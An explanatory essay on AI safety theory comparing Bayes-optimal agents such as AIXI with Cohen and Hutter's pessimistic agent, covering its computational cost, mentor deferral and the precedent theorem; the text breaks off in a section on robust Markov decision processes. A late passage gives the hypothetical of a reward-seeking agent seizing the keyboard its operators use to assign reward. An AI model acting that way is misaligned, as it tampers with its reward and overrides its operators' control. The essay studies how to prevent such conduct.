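# Pessimistic reinforcement learning and Bayes-optimal reasoning: what each costs to compute and how well each can be approximated

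## Acting on uncertain beliefs: expected value and worst case

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn from rewards. The agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a number (the reward) from its environment. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. It doesn't know at the start how the environment works, and for a long time it has to act while several accounts of the environment still fit everything it has seen.

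There are two main rules for acting on uncertain beliefs. A Bayesian agent averages over the hypotheses that remain possible, weighted by their probabilities. A pessimistic agent plans for the worst of the hypotheses it takes seriously. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) defined a pessimistic agent and proved that, if it is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause an unprecedented event. They noted that the agent is intractable, meaning that outside very simple settings, computing its choices takes more time or memory than any real machine has. The ideal Bayesian agent is also intractable, but a large literature describes ways to approximate it.

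### Histories, world-models and value

At time step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history, written $h_{<t}$, is the full record of actions, observations and rewards before step $t$. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every history. A world-model is a hypothesis about the environment: it gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the history so far and the action taken. A policy and a world-model together fix the probability of every possible future, and so they also fix how much reward to expect. Cohen and Hutter define the value of a policy $\pi$ under a world-model $\nu$ as

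$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\left(\mathbb{E}[r_t] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[r_{t+2}] + \dots\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the expectation, given the history so far, when $\pi$ picks the actions and $\nu$ generates the responses. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight; without it the infinite sum could diverge. The factor $1-\gamma$ rescales the sum so that the value lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does. For example, a constant reward of 0.6 has value 0.6.

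Discounting also limits how far ahead an agent needs to plan. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis with small working versions of these agents, uses an effective horizon. This is the number of steps after which only a negligible share of the total weight remains. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the weight.

The agent's beliefs are probabilities over world-models. They start as a prior, and as the history grows, Bayes' rule updates them to a posterior by multiplying each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, then rescaling the weights so that they sum to 1. For example, if three models have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and they gave probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 to what happened, their new weights are about 0.76, 0.22 and 0.02. A model with weight zero can never recover, so Bayesians give every hypothesis in the class some positive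 prior weight. This doesn't help if the true model isn't in the class, but most of the theory, for both Bayesian and pessimistic agents, assumes that it is.

### Why states don't recur, and what a trap is

Most work on reinforcement learning makes the stronger assumption that the environment is a finite Markov decision process. In such a process, the environment is always in one of a limited number of states, the agent can see which one, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action. This assumption helps because an agent that keeps returning to the same states can try each action several times and count the results. Caution is also easy, because a weak agent in a simple environment could watch a trusted mentor and take only actions it has seen the mentor take in the current state.

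Cohen and Hutter drop the assumption because it fails where caution matters most. In a complex environment, an agent rarely meets the same state twice, and if the environment changes over time, an action that was safe in some state last month may not be safe there now. They therefore let their world-models depend on the entire history. Aslanides points out that one can formally restore the Markov property by including enough of the history in the state. But if the state has to contain the whole history, it never recurs, so there are no repeat visits to count.

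Many results also need to assume ergodicity, which means roughly that the agent can always get back to where it was. This assumption fails if the environment contains a trap, which is a situation with very low reward and no way out, or more loosely any mistake the agent can't undo. Traps are a problem for the usual standard for learning agents, asymptotic optimality, which requires that the agent's value eventually match that of the best policy. Once an agent is in a trap, every policy is equally good, so the agent meets the standard whatever it does. And Aslanides notes that an agent in an uncertain environment with traps can't be asymptotically optimal unless it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into one. An agent can't use trial and error to learn to avoid a mistake it can make only once. It has only its beliefs to go on beforehand, so the rule it uses to choose actions based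 on those beliefs matters a great deal.

### Two rules and an example

The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value averaged over world-models, with the posterior $w(\nu \mid h_{<t})$ as weights:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

The worst-case or max-min rule first fixes a set $S$ of world-models. It scores each policy by its lowest value in that set, the pessimistic value, and picks the policy with the highest score:

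$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in S}\ V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

Suppose an agent gives three models, A, B and C, posterior weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A cautious action gives a reward of 0.6 in all three. A bold action gives 1.0 in A, 0.9 in B and 0 in C. The agent can also inspect first, which reduces its reward by 0.05 but reveals which model is true, and then take the better action for that model.

| | A (0.7) | B (0.2) | C (0.1) | Average | Worst case |
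|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bold | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Inspect first | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.55 |

The rules favor different actions when choosing between the first two options. The bold action has the better average, 0.88 against 0.6, but the cautious action has the better worst case. The bold action would keep the better average until C's weight rose to about 39%, with the weights of A and B shrinking in proportion. This is partly because no outcome on this scale is worse than 0. If the bold action led to a loss of more than 2.8 under C, the cautious action would have the better average.

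The third row shows that the agents also differ in whether they will pay for information. A Bayes-optimal agent pays when the expected benefit exceeds the fee, as it narrowly does here. The max-min agent doesn't pay, because in its worst case the inspection only confirms that the cautious action was right, and the fee is lost. Because pessimism discourages exploration, Cohen and Hutter's agent can hand decisions to a mentor.

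To use the max-min rule, someone must first choose the set of models. If C is left out, the worst case of the bold action rises from 0 to 0.9, and even a pessimistic agent takes it. If the set includes every model with any positive weight, a rich class will contain one in which the reward is zero forever whatever the agent does. Every policy then has a worst case of 0, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one over another. Cohen and Hutter's agent takes the most probable models until they cover a fixed share of the posterior.

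The classical argument for averaging is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which shows that preferences obeying a few consistency conditions amount to maximising the expectation of some utility. The theorem takes the probabilities as given. Advocates of imprecise probability object that an agent may know too little to assign meaningful probabilities, and a worst case over a set of distributions is one natural way to act on such ignorance. The objection to the worst case is that it ignores whatever the agent does know about the relative probability of the models in the set. In the example, the cautious agent gives up 0.28 of expected value because of a model with a weight of one in ten, and it would give up as much for a weight of one in a thousand if that model were in the set.

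Expected value and worst case also differ in structure, which affects computation. A weighted mixture of world-models is itself a world-model, so once a Bayesian agent has formed the mixture, it plans in a single environment. A pessimistic agent has no such single model to plan in, because which model is worst depends on the policy. Cohen and Hutter remark that their formula makes it look as if the agent believed in an adversary.

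### AIXI, the Bayesian ideal

In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed a class of world-models that includes every environment a computer program could simulate. The Bayes-optimal agent over that class is AIXI. Its prior gives an environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. If one environment's shortest program is ten bits longer than another's, its prior weight is about a thousandth as large.

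Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI doesn't earn the most reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under that prior. It therefore inherits any faults of the prior, and these can be serious. Aslanides reviews a theorem by Jan Leike and Hutter on what they call dogmatic priors. For any computable policy, such as sitting still, there is a prior with positive weight on every computable environment under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. Such a prior puts most of its weight on models in which any departure from the policy leads straight into a trap. An agent that averages over models can therefore be as timid as any pessimistic agent if its prior gives enough weight to such traps. AIXI is still the reference point. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents an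 agent that predicts its future rewards directly, without world-models, and justifies it by proving that it comes within a small margin of Bayes-optimality in the long run.

Nobody can run AIXI, because weighing the programs requires knowing which of them reproduce the history, and no general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will eventually print something or run forever (the halting problem). *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how far AIXI is from being computable. The mildest kind of incomputability is limit computability, where a program gives provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one, though one never knows when they have settled. AIXI is not even limit computable, for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly equal value, and detecting a tie between two numbers that one can only approximate is harder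 than choosing either action. Second, the original definition of value has a technical problem, which is that it conditions on the agent's surviving forever. Leike and Hutter changed the definition and required only actions within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and the resulting agent is limit computable. AIXI can therefore be approximated in principle, but one cannot tell when the approximation has settled on its final answer.

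AIXI already has a little pessimism in it. Its class has to include programs that stop making predictions at some point, because no algorithm can filter them all out, and the probabilities such a program gives to the possible next events sum to less than 1. Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as a chance of death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) instead treat it as total ignorance, so they consider every way of assigning it and take the worst. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the result equals AIXI's standard value, because the worst assignment gives zero reward forever. The pessimistic interpretation is also slightly easier to compute. For a broad class of goals, a program can approach the worst-case value steadily from below, which isn't true of expected utility in general. AIXI still differs greatly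 from Cohen and Hutter's agent, because the worst case covers only the missing probability and AIXI still averages over which program is true. Wyeth and Hutter also say that their interpretation doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

### Four grades of difficulty

The cases below are intractable in different senses. In the most severe sense, a problem is incomputable, meaning that no program solves it in general, however long it runs. Exact AIXI is incomputable, and so are some problems that look much simpler. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey, reports that in a partially observable environment, where the agent sees only hints of the underlying state, finding even an approximately best policy over an infinite future is undecidable, although all the probabilities are known.

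A program can solve the next group of problems, but only in exponential time, so each small addition to the problem multiplies the work. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes AIXItl, the standard computable version of AIXI, which limits programs to $l$ bits and $t$ time steps. There are about $2^l$ programs to try, so each extra bit doubles the number. Toy problems grow in the same way. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter tested agents on small square grids. Updating the agents' beliefs takes time proportional to the number of models, and a 6×6 grid in which every tile may be one of two types gives $2^{36}$, or about 70 billion, models. The work of looking ahead also grows exponentially with the number of steps. The agents have 5 actions, each of which may lead to up to 48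 combinations of observation and reward, so a full search six steps deep has nearly $2 \times 10^{14}$ branches.

These figures describe the obvious method, and a faster one may exist. For some planning problems, complexity theorists have shown that every method needs exponential time. For many more, they know only that the problem is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which one can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes", and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. PSPACE, which contains NP, is the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, with no limit on time. Deciding whether any policy in a partially observable environment reaches a given value is PSPACE-complete, which means it is PSPACE-hard and also in PSPACE. Leike and Hutter note that this holds even when actions never change the hidden state, so not knowing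 a fixed fact is enough to make planning hard.

Since October 2026, it has been wrong to treat "NP-hard" as a synonym for "needs exponential time". *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes OpenAI's proof that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, has an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential $2^{cn}$, though still far faster than any polynomial. Whether NP-hard problems have polynomial algorithms is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026 (Eurasia Review, *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*).

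The easiest grade is polynomial time, where the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Planning in a fully observable Markov decision process with known probabilities takes time polynomial in the number of states. This helps only if there are few states, and 36 yes-or-no facts are enough to produce about 70 billion of them.

All these grades describe the hardest instances of a problem, and most of them apply to exact answers. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often work well in practice with far less computation than the worst-case bounds. We therefore need not give up on either ideal because it is intractable in general.

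### Which ideal is easier to approximate?

Neither Bayes-optimality nor pessimism can be computed exactly in practice, but one may be easier to approximate than the other. Cohen and Hutter expected good heuristics for Bayesian reasoning, once found, to serve the pessimistic agent as well. The three-model example gives some reason for doubt. Suppose an approximation saves work by dropping the least probable model, C. The averaging agent then acts boldly instead of inspecting first, and its true average falls from 0.89 to 0.88. In general, such an agent loses at most $\delta$ in value when models with a total weight of $\delta$ are dropped. The agent that was guarding against all three models also acts boldly, and its worst case falls from 0.6 to 0.

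Errors in the weights hurt the averaging agent more than the pessimist. The minimum over a fixed set of models doesn't depend on the weights, so a pessimist can get them badly wrong and still choose correctly, provided that the set contains the right models. An averaging agent needs at least roughly correct weights. A heuristic that finds the few most probable models and estimates their weights well may be enough for a Bayesian agent, but it can miss the improbable model that determines the pessimist's choice.

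## The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter and the cost of running it

In the agent that Cohen and Hutter defined, the designer doesn't pick the models to guard against. The designer sets one number between 0 and 1, the pessimism level β, and the agent's posterior does the rest. At each time step the agent updates the weights of its world-models by Bayes' rule and ranks the models from the most probable down. It then takes models from the top until their total weight exceeds β. If $\nu^1, \nu^2, \dots$ are the models in order of weight, the set is

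$$\mathcal{M}_t^\beta = \{\nu^1, \dots, \nu^k\}, \quad \text{with the smallest } k \text{ such that } \sum_{i=1}^{k} w(\nu^i \mid h_{<t}) > \beta$$

The agent looks at all deterministic policies, which give a single action for every history, and picks the one with the best minimum value over this set:

$$\pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

The agent takes the first action of that policy, then repeats the process at the next step with new weights and perhaps a different set of models. The design reverses an earlier one by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, whose agent plans for the best case in a finite set of models to encourage exploration.

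In the three-model example, A, B and C have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With β = 0.85, the agent stops after A and B, which together cover 0.9, and without C it acts boldly. With β = 0.95, it also includes C and acts cautiously. Every β from 0.7 to just under 0.9 gives the same two models, and the agent adds C once β reaches 0.9. New evidence can also change which models the agent includes. If C's weight fell below 0.05, an agent with β = 0.95 would drop it and act boldly.

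### Deferring to the mentor

A pessimistic agent acting alone may avoid a good course of action forever because it has never seen the results. So at every step the agent can let a mentor choose the action. The mentor may be a human or a policy that the designers already trust. In addition to its posterior over world-models, the agent keeps a posterior over mentor-models, which are guesses at the mentor's policy, and updates it only on the steps when the mentor acts.

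To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, each with probability equal to its posterior weight (Thompson sampling). It computes $X$, the value of the drawn mentor-model in the drawn world-model, and $Y$, the pessimistic value of its own best policy. It also draws a positive random number $Z$, for example from the range 0 to 2. It defers if $X > Y + Z$ or if $Y = 0$. The second condition means that for every policy, some model in the set predicts no reward.

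Suppose the agent in the example has β = 0.95 and is sure that the mentor would act boldly. Then $Y$ is 0.6. The agent draws model A with probability 0.7. The mentor's value under A is 1.0, so the agent defers if $Z$ is below 0.4, which happens 20% of the time. It draws B with probability 0.2 and then defers 15% of the time. If it draws C, it doesn't defer. Overall, it defers 17% of the time. Once the mentor has explored by acting boldly and has received a reward, C is refuted, and the agent will act boldly by itself from then on.

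Some other designs rely on a mentor who watches the agent and steps in when something looks dangerous. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one they would never carry out themselves. In their design, the mentor only has to act sensibly when asked. The mentor gives the agent a minimum level of performance, while pessimism makes the agent cautious.

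### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's true policy is among its mentor-models, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some fixed positive amount. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the value of the pessimistic policy is at least as high as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor tends to zero.

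In Bayesian prediction, every model eventually either predicts correctly what the agent will see or loses its weight. All the models in the set therefore come to make the same predictions about the consequences of what the agent actually does, though they may still differ about actions that nobody takes. Suppose that the mentor's policy stayed better than the agent's by some fixed margin. Under the sampling rule, the agent would keep deferring with at least some fixed probability, so it would see the mentor's next action often enough to predict its results correctly. If the advantage came from that next step, the pessimistic value of copying the mentor would be higher than that of the agent's own policy, and the agent would copy the mentor. So the advantage has to come later. The same reasoning applies to two steps, then three, and so on. But rewards more than $k$ steps away can contribute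 at most $\gamma^k$ to the value, which for large $k$ is less than the supposed margin, so the mentor's policy cannot stay better by that margin.

The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin at every step to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. At every level of pessimism β, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, so raising β doesn't make the agent merely imitate the mentor.

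These results hold only in the limit, and they don't include an estimate of how long the agent takes to get there. Cohen and Hutter note that traps rule out the usual bounds on lost reward in general environments. However, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, proved rates of convergence relative to the mentors for a simpler successor whose caution comes from expected value.

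### The precedent theorem

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. An event $E$ is a set of histories that end in an action, and it happens at the moment when the current history belongs to the set. It could be pressing a certain button, or the point at which some disaster becomes almost certain. Cohen and Hutter prove that with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

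the agent never, in its whole lifetime, takes the action that makes $E$ happen for the first time. If $E$ does happen, the mentor chose the action. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment $\mu$, and $c_E$ is a positive constant that is smaller for events that are harder to describe. As β approaches 1, the probability approaches 1.

The designers need only an upper limit on how much computation it takes to decide whether the event has happened, because this limit determines which world-models the agent has to consider. They don't have to define the event or be able to recognise it. One such event is the agent taking an action that the mentor would never take. If it takes little enough computation to decide whether this has happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes such an action.

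The guarantee covers only the single step that completes the event, as the coin example shows. Let $E$ be the moment when an observer becomes 99% sure that the coin is biased toward heads. Because the agent favors heads, $E$ is certain to happen eventually at any β, if the observer's alternative hypothesis is a small enough bias. This does not contradict the theorem, because with β near 1, the agent will probably bring the count close to the threshold, and a flip by the mentor will carry it over. Choosing a different event, such as "the agent takes an action that will eventually lead to $E$ with probability at least $p$", can close this gap. But as Cohen noted when introducing the paper on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, this event may take much more computation to decide than $E$, and then the agent needs a larger class of models.

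### Why it works: a copy of the truth

The proof uses one model, $\mu_E$, for each event $E$. This model behaves exactly like the true environment until $E$ happens, after which the reward is zero forever.

The copy has to be in the agent's class. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. A program for $\mu_E$ runs $\mu$ and also checks at every step whether $E$ has just happened. Since it makes $t$ checks in the first $t$ steps, each check can use only about $1/t$ of the time limit. For example, if the limit is proportional to $t^2$, the check at step $t$ can take time proportional to $t$, about enough to read the history once.

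As long as $E$ hasn't happened, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ give the same probability to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule therefore keeps the ratio of their weights fixed at $c_E$, so $w(\mu_E) = c_E\,w(\mu)$.

The models outside the set have a total weight of less than $1-\beta$, so if the copy has more weight than that, it must be in the set. Every policy that starts by causing $E$ then has a pessimistic value of 0, since it earns nothing under the copy. The agent therefore doesn't cause $E$, because it prefers a policy with a positive pessimistic value if there is one and defers if there isn't.

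Bad luck could make the true model $\mu$ look improbable, which would also lower the weight of the copy until it drops out of the set. This is unlikely, because the chance that the weight of $\mu$ ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. Cohen and Hutter explain this bound in terms of betting. The inverse of the weight moves like the price of a share in a fair market, with an expected change of zero. If the price rose to $c$ times its starting value with a probability above $1/c$, one could buy at the start, sell after such a rise, and make a profit on average. The copy is sure to stay in the set unless the weight of $\mu$ falls to $(1-\beta)/c_E$, and substituting this into the bound gives the theorem.

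### Four costs

An appendix to the paper gives an algorithm for the agent. The algorithm chooses actions within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the best, an allowance Leike and Hutter also needed to make AIXI limit computable. Its computational demands have four separate sources.

The first is computing the posterior, which requires a sum over infinitely many models to rescale the weights. The algorithm therefore goes through the models in order of prior weight, updates each one on the whole history, and keeps track of the total prior weight still unchecked. It stops when the unchecked models could no longer change which models belong in the set. This can take very long even in a simple world. Suppose the agent has watched 100 tosses of a fair coin. A fair-coin model assigns that record a probability of $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$, while some unchecked model may have predicted every toss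 correctly. With β = 0.95, the algorithm has to continue until the unchecked prior weight is below about $4 \times 10^{-32}$. If the prior halves with every bit of program length, that means going through programs about 100 bits long, of which there are about $10^{30}$.

Looking ahead is the second computational burden. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an allowed error of 0.01, the algorithm has to plan 459 steps ahead. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, each step has eight possibilities, so there are $8^{459}$ possible futures, or about $10^{414}$. The algorithm assigns a value to each one and works backward to the present. The deferral rule then needs a second sum over the same futures to find the mentor's value in the sampled model. With a discount factor of 0.9, planning 44 steps ahead is enough, but that still leaves about $5 \times 10^{39}$ futures, which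 is too many to compute.

Third, the agent has to minimise over models. For every action at every point in every possible future, the algorithm computes the expected value under each model in the set and keeps the lowest, which multiplies the work of looking ahead by the number of models. The published algorithm is already a shortcut, because it takes the minimum separately at each future step, while the definition takes it once for the whole policy.

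The last cost comes from very improbable models, and the precedent theorem shows how improbable they can be. Take an event that adds 50 bits to the program for the true environment, so that $c_E = 2^{-50}$ under a prior that halves with each bit. This is a simple event, since 50 bits is about the length of six typed characters. Let the true environment start with a weight of 0.5, and accept a failure probability of 0.01. Then

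$$1 - \beta = 0.01 \times 2^{-50} \times 0.5 \approx 4 \times 10^{-18}$$

The 64-bit arithmetic that most programs use rounds a β this close to 1 to exactly 1, so a programmer would have to store $1-\beta$ instead. The set also has to include the copies for every other unprecedented event that is at least as simple, and up to $2^{50}$ of them (about $10^{15}$) can fit into the remaining weight. For an event that takes 1,000 bits to describe, which is only 125 characters, $1-\beta$ would have to be about $5 \times 10^{-304}$.

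The prior weight $w(\mu)$ in the bound is tiny when the class is rich. Cohen and Hutter note that the mentor can act alone for a while at the start, and the agent can then use the resulting posterior as its prior. By then the true model may have a large weight. Experience doesn't improve the factor $c_E$ in this way, because until $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish the true model from its copy.

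### What the Bayes-optimal agent shares

A Bayes-optimal agent with the same class of models also has the first two computational problems, since it needs a posterior over the same infinite list and has the same $8^{459}$ futures to consider. It does not have the third, because it can merge its models into one mixture and plan in that.

The two agents differ most in the fourth cost. The Bayesian agent can drop models with a total weight of 0.01 and still keep its loss of value below 0.01. In the 50-bit example, the pessimist can drop models with a total weight of no more than $4 \times 10^{-18}$. This tighter limit also raises the first cost, computing the posterior, which both agents share, because the pessimist's algorithm has to search the list of models much further before it can safely ignore the rest.

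Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that they gave up tractability to get their result. They hope that tractable approximations will preserve the result in practice, and perhaps in theory too. They also expect better Bayesian heuristics to help. This is plausible for the first two costs, since either agent could use a faster way to update beliefs or search through futures, but much less plausible for the fourth.

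Cohen later worked on how to quantify uncertainty. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, a thesis by Cohen and Osborne (2023), says that pessimistic agents need better algorithms for this and contributes one for Gaussian processes, a standard method for fitting a curve to data with a margin of error at every point. The usual computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, while the new one takes time only slightly more than proportional to that number. It also clearly outperforms the existing fast methods on regression benchmarks. This makes one kind of posterior fast to compute, but a world-model that depends on the whole history is much more complicated than a curve.

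### Why a smaller class of models doesn't help

A designer could make the agent tractable by choosing a very simple class of models, such as a few hundred environments with a limited number of states. The agent will still plan for the worst case among its most probable models, but the precedent theorem no longer applies if the class lacks the copies. When the agent considers an action that would cause $E$, it will have no model in which $E$ is a disaster, and raising β can't add one from outside the class.

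The theorem doesn't strictly need a rich class. Cohen and Hutter remark that the proof works for any class that contains, for each of its models and each event of concern, a copy of the model in which that event ends all reward. With 100 basic models and 20 events, 2,100 models would be enough to protect against each event separately, but somebody would have to list the 20 events. Cohen and Hutter designed the agent because nobody can list every bad outcome in a complex environment, and a designer who could might simply forbid them. The rich class takes so much computation because it has to cover events that nobody has listed.

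Lowering the limits on time and memory shrinks both the class of world-models and the agent's protection more gradually. If world-models may use only time proportional to $t$, each check must finish in a fixed amount of time, however long the history is. The agent is then protected against an event that is visible in the latest action, but perhaps not against one that can be detected only from the whole history. Ebtekar and Cohen observe that the algorithm is still "very slow" even if protection is restricted to events that a program can decide quickly.

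An approximation is also unlikely to keep the copies by accident, because most approximations keep models that are simple and predict well. A copy predicts all the existing data exactly as well as the true model does, but its program is longer. Any method that selects the simpler of two equally accurate models will therefore discard the copy.

### What an approximation could lose

Cohen was less hopeful on the Alignment Forum than in the paper, calling the agent "definitely not tractable". Cohen expected the most powerful approximations to replace proper Bayesian reasoning and planning with whatever AI methods are state of the art, and thought it possible that nobody would ever find an approximation that kept the safety results intact. Cohen suggested replacing the minimum with an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits the past and makes the agent's plan look bad.

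Suwandi (2026) makes this worry more exact in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, which covers agents that plan with a learned predictor in place of an exact Bayesian mixture. The predictor has a small average error on its training data, but this doesn't guarantee accurate values once an agent acts on the predictions. In a two-step example, the first observation is 1 with a small probability $p$, so a 1 is rare in the way unprecedented events are. After a 0, the predictor is perfect. After a 1, the exact mixture gives the correct next observation probability 1, while the predictor gives it only 1/2. As $p$ gets smaller, the average error goes to zero, but an agent that has seen a 1 can still be wrong about the value of its situation by 1/2.

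Suwandi also found that an approximate agent can defer at exactly the same moments as the ideal one and still be unsafe. In Suwandi's example, two environments are equally probable, and the action that succeeds in one fails in the other. Neither agent defers. In one environment the ideal agent always succeeds and the approximate agent always fails, even when the predictor's error is arbitrarily small. In the other environment the outcomes are reversed. The example is somewhat artificial, because the two actions are tied and the ideal agent succeeds in the first environment only because of how it breaks the tie. But it shows that checking when an approximate agent defers isn't enough to establish that it is safe, since it chooses its own actions the rest of the time.

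Suwandi's agents maximise an average, so these examples don't directly apply to the 2020 agent. But a minimum is probably no less sensitive to errors, because one wrong value in one model can change it.

### Would a safe agent ever act?

Computation aside, an agent that is pessimistic enough to be safe may not be useful. Cohen wrote in the forum post that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it began to act, and that it wasn't clear how useful the agent would be at a trustworthy level of pessimism. Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, commented on the post that an agent with β high enough for confidence in its safety may end up always deferring to the mentor. Shah compared pessimism to penalising an AI system for having a large impact on the world. Both are meant to rule out catastrophes without knowledge of what people value, and it's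 unclear whether any such method can be safe enough and still useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. Shah still thought the idea valuable, because avoiding drastic actions in new situations might be most of what safety requires.

Taken literally, "always" conflicts with the theorem that the probability of deferring tends to zero. But that theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and we can use the precedent theorem to estimate how long it could be. Let $E$ be the event that the clock reaches step $n$. $E$ happens whatever the agent does at step $n$, so if the copy for this event is in the set, every policy has a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent has to defer. Writing $n$ in a program takes about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits. Suppose the rest of the instruction takes 20 bits, the prior halves with each bit, and the weight of the true environment stays at 0.5. With $1-\beta =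 4 \times 10^{-18}$, the copy is then in the set for every $n$ up to about 145 million. At one decision per second, the mentor would have to make every decision for more than four years. If the event the designers want to avoid takes 100 bits to describe instead of 50, the period grows to about $2 \times 10^{22}$ steps, which at that rate is far longer than the age of the universe. Other priors would give other figures, but under this one Shah's "always" is close enough for practical purposes.

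Cohen and Hutter reply informally in an appendix, where they ask why anyone should prefer their agent to one that imitates the mentor. With almost no pessimism, the agent acts on its most probable model and should outperform a human at most tasks, since humans are far from optimal. Unless performance drops suddenly as β rises, a somewhat pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than the human. A 99% pessimistic agent will roughly act on any regularity in which a reasonable observer would have more than 99% confidence. To estimate its advantage, they suggest asking how often people fail to notice and exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have seen, and they hesitantly answer "very often".

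This is a fair argument for an agent with β = 0.99, but the precedent theorem requires a β much closer to 1, even for a 50-bit event. An agent can sometimes reach such confidence. If every observation halves the odds of the alternative, 58 observations bring them down to $4 \times 10^{-18}$. But past observations can't lower the odds of alternatives that agree with all of them and differ only in what they predict next, and the copies are all of this type.

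A lower β might still prevent some disasters. Cohen and Hutter consider an agent whose reward a person types in at a keyboard. The agent may have one model in which reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and another in which it depends on which keys are pressed. Under the second model, the best plan is to seize the keyboard. A Bayes-optimal agent might try this to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set wouldn't, because seizing the keyboard has a low value under the first model. β only has to be high enough for the set to include that model, which should have substantial weight. Cohen expected this to take much less pessimism than the theorem requires for an event like "everyone is probably about to be dead". The paper presents the argument as a motivation for pessimism and doesn't claim that it settles the matter.

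In a later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen proposed ways to make the agent more useful. With more data from the mentor, even the worst plausible model would predict that certain actions are fine. The agent could also be pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether it is telling a lie, and weigh everything else by ordinary expected value. This would avoid much of the waiting, since a model in which all reward ends at step $n$ could no longer rule out an action on its own. But somebody has to choose the questions and supply examples of truths and lies, so the protection no longer extends to disasters that nobody thought of. Cohen also argued that if pessimism does hamper the agent too much, the failure is at least graceful rather than catastrophic.

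## Planning for the worst case over a set of models

An agent that plans for the worst case can assume that one model holds for the whole future, or it can let the worst case change from step to step. The choice affects both how hard the planning is and how cautious the agent becomes. Most of what researchers know about it comes from work on robust Markov decision processes. In these, the planner doesn't know the transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to the next) but knows a set that contains them, the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The planner picks a policy $\pi$, and an imagined adversary then picks the transition probabilities $P$ from the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ to make the return $R(\pi, P)$, the expected discounted sum of rewards, as low as possible:

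$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi, P)$$

This is the max-min rule again, but the set usually contains infinitely many models, such as every model within some distance of an estimate from data. If the method used to build the set includes the true model 95% of the time, the chosen policy earns at least its worst-case return at least 95% of the time.

Cohen and Hutter object that this research assumes the transition probabilities are approximately known everywhere. An agent would have to explore every state to learn them, including the failure states it was supposed to avoid. But the mathematics of taking the minimum over a set of models doesn't depend on how the set was obtained, so it applies to their agent too. Cohen and Hutter also cite Chris Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

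### Working backward

When the probabilities are known, a planner can solve a Markov decision process by working backward. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for the best action, so a planner that knows the values one step later can calculate the values now. For the worst case, the planner adds a minimum:

$$v(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

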